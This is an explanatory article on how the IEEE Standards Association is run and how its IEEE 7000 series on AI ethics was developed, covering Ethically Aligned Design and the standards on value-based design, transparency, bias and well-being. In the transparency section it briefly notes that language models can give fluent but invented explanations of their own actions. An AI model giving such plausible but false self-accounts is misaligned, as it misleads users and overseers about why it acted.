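# The IEEE Standards Association's leadership and the IEEE 7000 series on AI ethics

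## How IEEE SA is led, and how it took up AI ethics (2012 to 2016)

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) is the part of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, that develops and publishes technical standards. Standards set common requirements or methods so that products from different makers work together or reach a known level of quality. IEEE SA's best-known standards are those for Wi-Fi. Since 2016 its volunteers have also been writing the IEEE 7000 series, which covers ethical questions such as bias, privacy and transparency in the design of AI and other systems.

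IEEE SA has a paid staff under a managing director, but volunteers hold nearly all the formal power over what becomes a standard. Konstantinos Karachalios was managing director when the ethics work began, and official biographies give him much of the credit for it. How much he deserves depends partly on what a managing director can do.

### Who decides what

A project begins in a Standards Committee, a group within IEEE that supervises standards work in its own field. Once the committee first decides to start a project, the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives it six months to submit a Project Authorization Request, the formal proposal for a new standard. The New Standards Committee, or NesCom, then examines the request. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *Overview of NesCom* (2024), it must make sure that the project falls within IEEE's scope,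 that the right part of IEEE is in charge of it, and that interested parties are properly included in the work. NesCom then makes a recommendation to the IEEE SA Standards Board, which makes the decision.

A working group of volunteers then writes the draft. According to training slides from the IEEE Standards Association, the group reviews and revises its text until it considers it mature, then individuals vote on it in a ballot. The draft needs consensus to go further. A Review Committee advises the Standards Board, which gives or withholds final approval. During this process, the project's number starts with a P, as in P7003. The published standard drops the P and adds a year, as in 7003-2024.

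A Board of Governors sits above all this. The IEEE SA operations manual makes it responsible for policy, financial oversight and IEEE SA's public positions (IEEE Standards Association, 2026). The IEEE SA president, whom the members elect for two years, chairs the board and cannot serve two terms in a row. The governors also appoint the Standards Board, which has 18 to 26 voting members and reviews projects for consensus, due process, openness and balance. The manual requires all technical decisions to be made below that board, at the level of the Standards Committee or lower, and the governors do not hear appeals on technical grounds. In practice, this gives a working group and its chair the most say over what a standard requires.

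The managing director has comparatively little formal power. The post is a staff job that reports to IEEE's executive director, not to the elected president. The managing director or another staff member serves as secretary of the Standards Board, a role without a vote. The managing director also has no vote on the small council that can act for the governors between meetings, and so cannot authorise a project or approve a standard. (These are the rules as of 2026; details may have differed a decade earlier.) The post does offer a staff, a public platform, and the means to gather people under IEEE's name before any standards project exists.

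### A patent official takes over

Judith Gorman held the post from 1998 until she retired in 2012. She joined IEEE's staff in 1984 to direct the publishing and marketing of standards. According to IEEE's awards booklet (IEEE, 2013), she played a pivotal part in setting up a corporate programme in 2004.

The successor, Karachalios, came from outside. James Prendergast, then IEEE's executive director, told IEEE's directors of the appointment on 27 June 2012, in a message that was forwarded the next day to colleagues on an IEEE standards committee (Paul, 2012, *New Managing Director of the IEEE-SA*). Karachalios would start on 20 August, report directly to Prendergast and sit on IEEE's Management Council. He had a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety from Stuttgart and had spent 25 years at the European Patent Office, where he headed its academy, managed technical cooperation with Africa and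 the Middle East, and served as envoy to several United Nations bodies. He had also co-edited a book of scenarios about how intellectual property regimes might evolve by 2025 and what legitimacy they might have.

Prendergast presented Karachalios as an authority on standards and intellectual property and did not mention ethics, so it seems unlikely that IEEE hired him to start an ethics programme. However, the scenarios book suggests he was already used to treating technical rules as a political matter.

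Karachalios has said that engineers share responsibility for what their systems do to people. He explained this view most fully on 17 October 2017 to the UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) records the exchange. He argued that engineers should build in safety, dignity and privacy from the beginning, much as bridge builders make sure a bridge will stand before anyone crosses it. He bluntly criticized the profession for falling far short of this: "The engineering community must stop being a war machine against society."

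When a member asked about biased algorithms in the same session, he rejected the idea that technology is neutral: "You can never be neutral; it is us." The argument is that designers have preferences, that these pass into the algorithms and the data, and that the danger is in presenting the result as plain fact. Nobody can remove every preference, but designers can make theirs explicit so that other people can hold someone to account for them. This aim is more modest than "unbiased AI" and probably more achievable.

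Karachalios wanted legislators to mandate human oversight of critical systems, and described IEEE SA's work as a first step: "We are making the soft approach before the hard approach comes." To show that a voluntary standard can matter, he pointed to Wi-Fi, which everybody uses because it is useful. But companies have a stronger incentive to adopt Wi-Fi than a standard on ethical design. A company that leaves Wi-Fi out of a laptop finds out at once, because the laptop cannot join the network, while a company that ignores an ethics standard may never notice a disadvantage.

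Karachalios returned to this theme in later statements. He attacked technologists' "self-serving perception of inherent innocence" in *The Five Singularities We Have Created*, an essay about children and technology. In an interview with the podcast Voices in AI, he objected to the term "artificial intelligence" because, he said, it takes attention away from human agency. In *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*, a talk he gave after leaving the post, he said that the people who build online platforms "cannot pretend anymore that we have nothing to do with the outcome". All of these statements, including the parliamentary evidence, came after the ethics programme had started, so they are better evidence of how he explained it than of what prompted it.

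### The Global Initiative

In the slides *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Newman (2017), a senior director on IEEE SA's staff, dated the first discussions to late 2015 and described that early phase only as "ad hoc work". The initiative launched publicly in April 2016 as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, and was later renamed the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems.

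IEEE SA set it up as an Industry Connections programme, a format for developing ideas that may later become standards. In its launch announcement, IEEE said that several committees would propose standards projects and language for codes of conduct, and that it planned to hold a first meeting in The Hague that August.

Volunteers filled the leading positions. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a notice for a January 2017 webinar, lists Raja Chatila as chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice-chair and John C. Havens as executive director. Chatila was a roboticist at the French national research centre CNRS and a past president of that IEEE society. Havens's background was less usual for a standards body. The IEEE Standards Association's *John C. Havens*, an official biography, mentions a senior social media job at the public relations firm Porter Novelli and more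 than 15 years as a professional actor. It also calls him the initiative's founding executive director and says he helped create the 7000 series. He now works for IEEE SA as a director.

The committees below them did the writing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, became co-chair of the committee on general principles. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), he recalled being asked to get involved.

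Karachalios told the Lords in London, "I launched the initiative on ethical aspects", with Winfield beside him as a fellow witness. He also said he was making sure the whole organisation gave weight to the data questions. The launch announcement, which quotes him as managing director, is consistent with his account of the launch. In an article for IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, he used "we" and gave IEEE SA's reasons for the initiative: to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of these technologies, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation. These sources suggest that he was a sponsor and public advocate who helped start the initiative and continued to support it.

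The official biographies go further. *Konstantinos Karachalios*, published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, says that on IEEE's Management Council he "championed" the expansion of IEEE's influence into social and ethical questions. The Carnegie Council's *Konstantinos Karachalios* has nearly the same sentences, which suggests a shared stock text rather than two independent accounts. The claim may well be true, but a biography of this kind is weak evidence for who persuaded whom inside a management body. Neither the parliamentary evidence nor the launch announcement shows Karachalios writing the principles or the standards.

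### Ethically Aligned Design

The initiative's main product was a long document of ethical principles and advice for people who build autonomous and intelligent systems. The first version, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), came out on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred people contributed to it. A separate committee wrote each of its eight sections, which list "issues" and give "candidate recommendations" for them.

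Under the general principles, all such systems should embody human rights, put the greatest benefit to humanity and the natural environment first, and reduce risks as they develop. These ideals lead to questions such as how to make sure that a system is accountable or transparent. Other sections are more concrete. According to the section on methods, engineering degrees leave out ethics, companies give staff little power to raise ethical concerns, and poor documentation gets in the way of ethical design. One question in the section on personal data is whether a person could have an "algorithmic guardian", software that looks after its owner's data. In the section on autonomous weapons, the committee wanted meaningful human control. Another section covers the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which was not yet a common subject for an engineering body in 2016.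 Computerworld's *Dear engineers*, a press report on the release, identified transparency, human involvement and care for consequences as the main themes.

Because of this breadth, many of the issues are open questions or worries, and an engineer who wanted to know what to change in their work would have found general advice more often than specific instructions.

The draft received over two hundred pages of comments. The second version, from late 2017, had five new sections and over 120 issues and recommendations, up from about eighty, according to a background paper by the IEEE Global Initiative. The number of contributors had passed 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, so the early group had presumably come mostly from Europe and North America. The First Edition, from 2019, was no longer a draft. It set out eight general principles: human rights, well-being,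 data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society announced it as a step "from principles to practice" and said the community around it included over 2,000 experts.

None of these versions is a standard, and none went to a ballot. The First Edition states that its views are the authors' and not necessarily IEEE's official position. This gave the committees freedom, which shows in the section on weapons, but it also meant that the recommendations did not bind anyone, including IEEE.

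### From recommendations to projects

The initiative's second task was to suggest standards to IEEE SA. Members brought ideas from their committees, and each idea then had to pass through the ordinary process of an authorisation request and a decision by the Standards Board. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* already lists three approved projects: P7000 on a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. These projects were under way before the document was public, and both they and the document drew on the same committees' discussions, so Karachalios's statement in his article that the series is based on the document is slightly misleading.

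Some links are easy to trace. Winfield's committee asked how to make systems transparent, and Winfield then chaired the working group for P7001. The "algorithmic guardian" reappears in P7006, on a software agent that would manage a person's data on that person's terms. P7003, on algorithmic bias, addresses a concern from the section on embedding values. By the time of Newman's slides there were seven projects, four of them about personal data, and by December 2017 there were eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) published the announcement of some of the later projects, including P7008, on "nudges" that a robot or program uses to influence its user's behaviour. None of the eleven was devoted to autonomous weapons, although they had their own section.

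P7000 was the first project in the series and, by IEEE SA's account, the first IEEE standards project to deal directly with putting ethical methods into practice. Its working group had to turn a call for better values into steps that an engineering team could follow, which took until 2021.

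## Writing IEEE 7000, a process for building values into systems (2016 to 2021)

The P7000 working group started in 2016 from a university textbook. Its author, Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, wanted to turn research on values in technology into a method that a software team could follow. She helped start the project and was its vice-chair until 2021. Ali Hessami chaired the group and, according to the IEEE UK and Ireland Section's *Former UK and Ireland Section Chair Launches First Generic Global Standard*, led its work on risk management. The standard contains most of Spiekermann's method, which she calls value-based engineering, but other members changed parts of it, and she would have defined some terms differently.

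### Five years of drafting

In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), Spiekermann recalls that the group surveyed its members twice and consulted industry to settle the standard's scope. It decided against a standard mainly about AI or algorithms, although that would have been a much smaller task, so IEEE 7000 covers systems of many kinds. Many members complained that engineers had too little time and freedom to work on anything besides a system's functions. Another worry was that managers plan a product in one process and engineers build it in another, so an ethical aim can get lost between the two. To fit existing practice, the group took ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an established systems engineering standard, as its first guide.

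Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, the control of data shared between connected systems, risk, and the ethical foundations. Spiekermann and Ruth Lewis, an Australian IT consultant, developed the idea of an "ethical value requirement", which links a value to a system's specification. Lee Barford, a mathematician and theologian, shaped much of the ethical detail, and Annette Reilly was technical editor. Discussions were often heated, and members disagreed about what the word "design" covers, whether an ethical system may have any faults at all, and how a company's pursuit of profit fits with ethics.

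The group spent two more years on revisions, answering over a thousand comments from three ballots. By Spiekermann's count, 154 experts took part at some point, but only 34 of them were members of the working group. Seventy-seven people voted on publication, with 93% approval. The Standards Board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, and IEEE SA launched the standard on 15 September.

Spiekermann has thanked Karachalios for his support, but he is not among the people whom she credits with the content.

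### From a first idea to a ranking of values

IEEE 7000 describes a process in 79 pages, and an organisation complies by carrying out the steps and keeping records. The standard does not set a permitted level of bias or a minimum level of privacy. The organisation's leaders must support the work, provide enough time and money for it, and let outsiders take part.

A "Value Lead" guides everyone through the steps. This person needs to know moral philosophy and the main concepts behind values such as privacy, and understand system development well enough to talk to engineers. The standard says the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", since managers and developers share the responsibility.

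Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, illustrate the process with a fashion retailer that wants to track the location of elderly customers in its shop. The team first writes a concept of operations, a rough description of what the system will do, who will use it and where the data will go. It also studies the place where the system will be used, here by visiting the shop. The analysis has to include outside services, because a cloud company that leaks location data would harm customers even if the retailer had been careful.

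Next, the team and representatives of the people whom the system might affect answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if many people used it?
- Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does it affect that are important enough to preserve in society?

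The standard encourages a fourth question from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition where that tradition goes beyond these three.

At this stage the team uses the theories only as prompts to find out which values are at stake. It does not have to add up the benefits and harms, as a utilitarian would, or ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, as a follower of Immanuel Kant would.

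The answers make a long, untidy list, which the Value Lead sorts using a three-layer account of value that Spiekermann took from the German philosopher Max Scheler. The top layer consists of core values, which are worth having for their own sake and are central to the system. The middle layer consists of value qualities, which the standard calls "value demonstrators". These are the ways in which a core value appears in practice or is damaged. The bottom layer consists of value dispositions, the characteristics of the system that make the qualities possible.

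In the shop, the core value that mattered most to the elderly customers was "helpfulness". One of its qualities is quick access to a sales assistant, and the matching disposition is a big green button in the app that summons one. Engineers can build only the button, and whether a customer gets help also depends on whether an assistant comes. Separating the value, quality and disposition therefore makes it harder for a team that has only built a feature to claim that it has "built in" a value.

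Privacy has a cluster of qualities. Customers may object to the sale of their data, but few would think of everything that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers. The team therefore uses the law and philosophical literature to complete each cluster.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters. The standard gives seven criteria for a good ranking:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
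2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own principles.
4. It keeps to any ethical principles that it has already announced.
5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

The customers put helpfulness above privacy, because they were happy to share their location in return for good service. But the organisation must also check the ranking against the law and human rights agreements. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, concluded that this check would put privacy back on top. A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler said only that it might, or that privacy would at least rank high enough for the system to comply. The weaker claim seems right,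 because more than one ranking could pass the check.

A team may also find that the harms outweigh the benefits. In that case, Spiekermann's method tells the company not to build the system.

### From a value to a feature

For each value quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. For informed consent, a quality of privacy, Spiekermann and Winkler give the requirement that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. A team can add a threshold to make this testable. The retailer might require that nine out of ten customers in a trial be able to explain what the app does with their location.

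In the next step, risk-based design, the team identifies threats that could stop the system from meeting each requirement and chooses a "control" against each one. One threat to informed consent is a long legal text that customers accept without reading. A suitable control could be a plain sentence on the first screen, with equally visible buttons for "yes" and "no". When a system endangers something critical, such as health, the team also estimates the likelihood and possible damage of each threat, and records the risk that remains. Some requirements need no software, such as the retailer employing enough assistants to answer the calls for help.

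Transparency management accompanies all these steps. Every link is numbered in a document called the Value Register, so that an auditor can trace the consent screen back through the requirement to informed consent and privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, also want the executives who endorsed the priorities to sign it. They point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where it took months to establish who had decided what. A register could shorten such a search, though managers who intend to deceive a regulator are unlikely to record the deception in it.

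### The case against lists of values

Spiekermann's method is partly a reaction to the many lists of ethical principles that companies and public bodies have published. A review of 84 such lists found that the five most common principles were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. Ethically Aligned Design also has its own list.

Spiekermann wants engineers to learn and respect these principles, but considers them insufficient, partly because they leave out values that matter in particular settings. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's voice assistant Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. An assistant from the Russian company Yandex answered that nobody had said life was fun. A designer has to choose between comfort and toughness, and the choice could affect many children who grow up with such a device. The five common principles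 give hardly any guidance on how to make it.

She also argues that a list narrows what people look for. Two groups of students in Vienna analysed the shop's tracking system. One had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important issue. The other had no list, went to the shop, talked to elderly customers and identified "help" instead. Spiekermann concludes that the list had "primed" the first group. However, meeting the customers might alone explain the difference, so a fairer test would have sent both groups to the shop.

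Her own process also uses lists later, when the team uses the GDPR to complete the clusters and checks its ranking against guidelines and human rights agreements. So the dispute is largely about timing. She wants teams to talk to people first and consult the lists afterwards. This seems sensible, because a list consulted afterwards can still catch what nobody mentioned and is less likely to limit the conversation. The rule isn't strict, though, as Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) suggest in *The Power of Ethics* that future projects could draw inspiration from their own catalogue of 187 values.

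### What the case studies tested

That catalogue came from an experiment on the three moral questions that Spiekermann ran with Kathrin Bednar, then her doctoral student. Over two semesters, 71 master's students in information systems each worked on one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine platform of a Viennese start-up. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they drew up a product roadmap, the usual plan of features that a company intends to add over time. They then had six hours of teaching on the three theories and answered the questions about the same product. To limit the effect of task order, the researchers counted each idea only once per participant.

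The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas related to values. The moral questions added 17.8 new ones, which covered a wider range and included more unusual ideas. The questions also led students to identify an average of ten possible harms, while the roadmaps contained none. Of the questions, the utilitarian one produced the most ideas, and the virtue one elicited 44 of the 47 character traits the students identified.

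Some descriptions of these results make them sound stronger than they are. Spiekermann and Winkler write that "each stakeholder" named 16 to 19 values on average across three case studies. Those figures match the averages for the three products in the experiment, so the "stakeholders" were evidently students, and the telemedicine figures are for teams of about two. In the same article, they report that ten times more harms were detected than in ordinary development, but the published comparison is ten against zero, which gives no ratio. In IEEE SA's launch announcement, *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* (2021), Spiekermann said that "test users", almost certainly the students, had found ten issues each, and that the method could lead to fewer project risks.

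The comparison also favours the moral questions because, unlike a roadmap, they ask about harm. Students told simply to list everything that could go wrong might have done as well without any philosophy. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the order was fixed and that students may differ from experienced product teams. They counted ideas without judging how useful each one was. The experiment covers only the search for values, not the later steps in which a team writes requirements and changes the design.

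The telemedicine start-up is a more realistic case. Its platform was to let patients talk by video to a doctor, who would refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. The students found 54 distinct harms and 63 positive values. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler counted 214 negative and 253 positive "value potentials", though these counts probably include many repeats. Naming the value potentials and grouping them into 14 clusters took several days. The original business plan had mentioned only 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience.

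The researchers advised the start-up to put knowledge first and help doctors consult each other on difficult cases. The chief executive preferred equality, meaning any patient could reach a good specialist. He also did not want to hear that ratings might cause rivalry and distrust among doctors. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and he gave up the ratings. This suggests the analysis had found a real weakness, though Spiekermann and Winkler do not say why the associations refused.

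Other applications have also gone beyond the classroom. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann in an interview that the method meant an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method to an existing system, a career-counselling chatbot, to identify which values mattered in its conversations and how the chatbot undermined them.

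None of these cases can show that a product built with IEEE 7000 is better for people than one built without it. To show this, researchers would have to compare similar products from teams that did and did not follow the standard, and keep observing users after launch.

### Philosophy, cost and who gets consulted

Spiekermann and Winkler discuss the objection that all three moral questions come from Western philosophy. They reply that other traditions also have ideas of good character, such as the *junzi* in Confucian ethics, and that people can answer the question about duty from their own culture. The fourth question is meant to cover what remains. However, they used only the three Western questions in the telemedicine case, so it did not test the fourth. The working group had members from several continents, but Spiekermann's list of their regions leaves out Africa and most of Asia.

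Scheler held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks, somewhat like truths of geometry, and that some are higher than others. Spiekermann and Winkler use this to argue that respect between doctors outranks the efficiency of a database, because respect is worth having for its own sake. Someone who doesn't believe in such an order has little reason to accept that conclusion. This objection applies less to the three layers, because a team can use them to organise its work without accepting Scheler's view of what values are.

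Spiekermann acknowledges that the method takes more time, money and cooperation, and that not every investor will pay for it. It also requires some control over suppliers, which is hard for small companies to get. The telemedicine start-up, for example, had a budget for five people and needed another firm's video software. Her main reply is that companies should begin early, before they have fixed their business model, and that the extra ideas can improve the product. The student experiment gives some evidence that the method produces extra ideas, but it did not measure whether they would repay the cost.

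The results also depend heavily on who takes part. In the student experiment, only 1.1% of the value ideas from the moral questions concerned the environment, although one of the products was a bicycle delivery app and another was an electronic toy that would become waste. The method addresses this by inviting critics, minorities and people who will never use the system, and by continuing to collect feedback after launch. For the telemedicine platform, the researchers identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, including young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation. Even so, the Value Lead has to judge which values are central, and the executives have great influence over the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler say that executives should not impose their priorities by "brute force", but the start-up's chief executive chose a different mission from the one they recommended.

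*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a comparison of ethics frameworks, describes the 7000 series as "highly developer-centric" and voluntary, and rates its coverage of deployment and monitoring as only partial. Value-based engineering calls for monitoring after launch, but it is hard to say what a company should measure. Spiekermann accepts that nobody can measure precisely whether a platform promotes a value such as knowledge. She and Winkler propose relying on users' accounts of their experience and on the Value Register, which documents the engineers' efforts. An auditor could use the register to check whether a company had followed the process and met its thresholds, but the company would have helped choose those thresholds.

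## Later standards, their chairs and a new managing director (2020 to 2026)

IEEE 7000 was not the first document in the series to be approved, and several more have followed it. The table shows the status of projects 7000 to 7014 in December 2026. It draws on IEEE's portfolio of AI standards, its project pages, and *PARs Under Development*, a list of projects and their chairs. The dates given are those of the Standards Board's approval for finished documents and of the current authorisation for most drafts.

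| Number | Subject | Chair | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns in system design | Ali Hessami | Standard | June 2021 |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency | Alan Winfield | Standard | December 2021 |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | Data privacy | Matthew Silveira | Standard | February 2022 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Ansgar Koene, then Gerlinde Weger | Standard | December 2024 |
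| IEEE P7004 | Child and student data | Boris Radanovic | Draft | June 2020 |
| IEEE 7005-2021 | Employers' handling of staff data | – | Standard | 2021 |
| IEEE P7006 | Personal data AI agent | Katryna Dow | Probably lapsed | End of 2021 |
| IEEE 7007-2021 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics | Edson Prestes | Standard | September 2021 |
| IEEE P7008 | Nudging | Sean Dougherty | Draft | June 2017 |
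| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Kenneth Wallace | Standard | May 2024 |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Human well-being | Laura Musikanski | Recommended practice | March 2020 |
| IEEE P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | Karen Bennet (acting) | Draft | Under way by 2019 |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Doc Searls | Standard | 2025 |
| IEEE P7013 | Facial analysis | Marie-José Montpetit | Working group dissolved | December 2019 |
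| IEEE 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Ben Bland | Standard | 2024 |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in AI partners | Andrew McStay | Recommended practice | 2026 |

Volunteers have finished eight of the eleven projects that existed at the end of 2017. P7004, which IEEE Transmitter (2017) announced in August 2017, and P7008 are still drafts after more than nine years, although P7004 has since received a new authorisation. P7006, the "algorithmic guardian", has probably lapsed. IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017) shows its authorisation running only to the end of 2021, and IEEE's later portfolio omits it. Part of the idea survives in 7012, which covers how people can propose privacy terms that machines can read and agree to.

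P7013 failed much sooner. It was about inclusion in automated facial analysis, and it had an obvious use. Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms* reported that officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason to ban facial recognition. But on 19 December 2019 the committee above the working group discussed the group's leadership and chances of progress, then dissolved the group on a motion from John Havens. The minutes (IEEE, 2019) show that the committee still wanted the work to go ahead and planned to decide whether to withdraw or reword the authorisation. P7013 is not in the later portfolio. The portfolio includes a 2023 facial recognition standard outside the series, but it covers functions, performance and security, so it is hardly a replacement.

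### Grading transparency

Winfield chaired the working group for IEEE 7001 until the end, as IEEE (2022) confirms. Unlike IEEE 7000, this standard grades the system itself.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explained the draft a few months before its approval. They define transparency as an honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that means something to the person who receives it. Handing over the source code of a care robot would therefore not make it transparent to the patient. The draft names five groups of people who need different things:

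- Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next.
- Bystanders and the wider public need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system. At higher levels, this can include source code and the origin of the training data.
- Accident investigators need a record of what happened before an accident and, ideally, of the system's own decisions.
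- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret all this, and may also want to know how well the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is there or not. For robots, the draft levels for users and accident investigators were roughly as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
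|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
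| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A well-designed product of 2021 would usually have met level 1. The working group deliberately made the higher levels more demanding, and most robots at the time could not meet levels 3 and 4 for users. Language models have since made it easy to build a machine that answers such questions fluently, but it is much harder to establish that the answer is the real reason for what the machine did. Because the definition requires honesty, a plausible but invented explanation should not earn level 3. Winfield and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that a system's account of itself can introduce errors, and that people may trust a system too much because it explains itself.

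To comply, a system needs to reach only level 1 for a single group, which a manufacturer could achieve with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant", and want companies to publish the result for each group. How high a system should score depends on the harm it could do, so they recommend an ethical risk assessment first.

Companies can use the levels in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment grades an existing system. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels a planned system must reach, so designers can include the necessary features from the start.

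The paper's example specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner. A fictional company, nextVac, makes cleaning robots for homes and now wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. After visiting some and talking to staff, it chooses levels 1 and 2 for users, which means a manual and an interactive online guide. It decides against levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. For the public it also chooses levels 1 and 2, so people can see where the sensors are and find out what data the robot stores.

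Safety certifiers get level 3, including a simulation of the robot. Investigators also get level 3, a log of the robot's high-level decisions without personal data. nextVac does not log the reasons for these decisions, since the robot does not learn and makes few decisions. Lawyers get level 4, because the company already has certified quality management and processes for ethical governance. It will also add an ethical risk assessment and keep full audit trails.

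The most useful part of this exercise may be the reasons for stopping at a certain level. If a hospital later cannot reconstruct an accident, it can look up who thought a fuller log unnecessary, and why.

More transparency can mean less privacy. In the paper's other example, a robot teddy bear, an explanation might reveal something personal about the child who owns it. An expert may also be able to inspect every part of a neural network without understanding what the whole will do. The working group had to write definitions that fit both a vacuum cleaner and a system that recommends loans. It hoped that others would write versions for particular fields, which Winfield and colleagues name as one measure of success. By that measure the standard has not done well so far, because IEEE lists follow-up projects to 7007, 7009, 7010 and 7014 but none to 7001.

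### Which biases to keep

Ansgar Koene, a researcher at the University of Nottingham when the work began, was the first chair of the working group on algorithmic bias. Gerlinde Weger later took over. The Standards Board approved IEEE 7003 on 11 December 2024, and IEEE (2025) gives 24 January 2025 as the publication date.

The group soon decided not to try to eliminate bias. IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, an article about the draft, explains why with the example of a shop that offers credit cards. The shop wants its algorithm to turn down people who probably cannot repay, so the algorithm is deliberately biased against them, but a bias against women would be unwanted. Christopher Clifton, the group's vice-chair, pointed out that an algorithm without any bias would have to decide at random.

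To tell the two apart, Koene suggests looking at what causes a difference in the results. The bias may be useful if the difference comes from a factor in the data that matters for the task, but it is probably unwanted if nobody can trace the difference to such a factor.

This test, which compares inputs with outputs, works for crude cases but cannot settle a harder one. Income affects whether someone can repay a loan. If the women in a town earn less than the men, an algorithm that looks only at income will refuse more women, and each refusal will have a relevant reason. Whether the shop should accept this depends on the law and on what its managers think is fair.

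The "bias profile" is meant to bring such questions into the open. In it, an organisation works out what the system is for, who uses it, who else it affects, and how high the risk of unwanted bias is. The shop's profile would have to cover the people it refuses as well as its cardholders. The organisation then decides whether to leave the algorithm alone, fix it or stop using it. Clare James, a member of the group, expected some companies to find this uncomfortable because they would have to ask whether their product really serves people.

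The group distinguishes three places where bias can enter:

- Developers may choose a poor target, as when a system for managing staff maximises output and ignores their health.
- The system may work less well for some people, as facial recognition often has for Black women.
- Users may misread the results, for example by accepting a chatbot's answer because it confirms what they already believe.

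Weger thinks that the developers of facial recognition did not intend its bias, and that a more diverse team would probably have noticed it before launch. An organisation should repeat the evaluation regularly and whenever it uses the system in a new setting, since the people in the data change. The standard includes criteria for choosing the data used to check an algorithm, and guidance on telling users which uses it has been validated for.

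Because a company decides for itself what it intends, it could complete a careful profile and still keep a bias that most outsiders would reject. But it would have to do so knowingly, and an auditor could read its reasons. IEEE's working group describes the aim as optimising "productive bias" and mitigating the harmful kind, though the actual decisions are likely to be less clear-cut.

The work began around the start of 2017 and took almost eight years. *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the Nottingham institute where Koene had worked, calls it a "7-year journey" but does not explain why it took so long. Some of the delay came late in the project. The current authorisation dates from September 2023, which suggests that the project had to renew or revise its mandate. In mid-2024, a forum user who signs as mu reported that the group was still responding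 to comments.

The group's breadth probably slowed its work. It consulted legal experts, presented the project at conferences, and surveyed its members several times to balance regions, genders, professions and sectors. A computer scientist and a discrimination lawyer can easily mean different things by "bias", which must have made it slow to agree on a text. But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because the equally mixed group behind IEEE 7000 needed only five years.

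### Well-being and governance

In March 2020, IEEE 7010 became the first document in the series to be approved. Laura Musikanski of the Happiness Alliance in Seattle chaired the group. *IEEE 7010*, an article that Musikanski and Havens wrote with two colleagues, presents the document as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. Strictly, it is a "recommended practice", a type of IEEE document that makes recommendations rather than setting requirements as a standard does.

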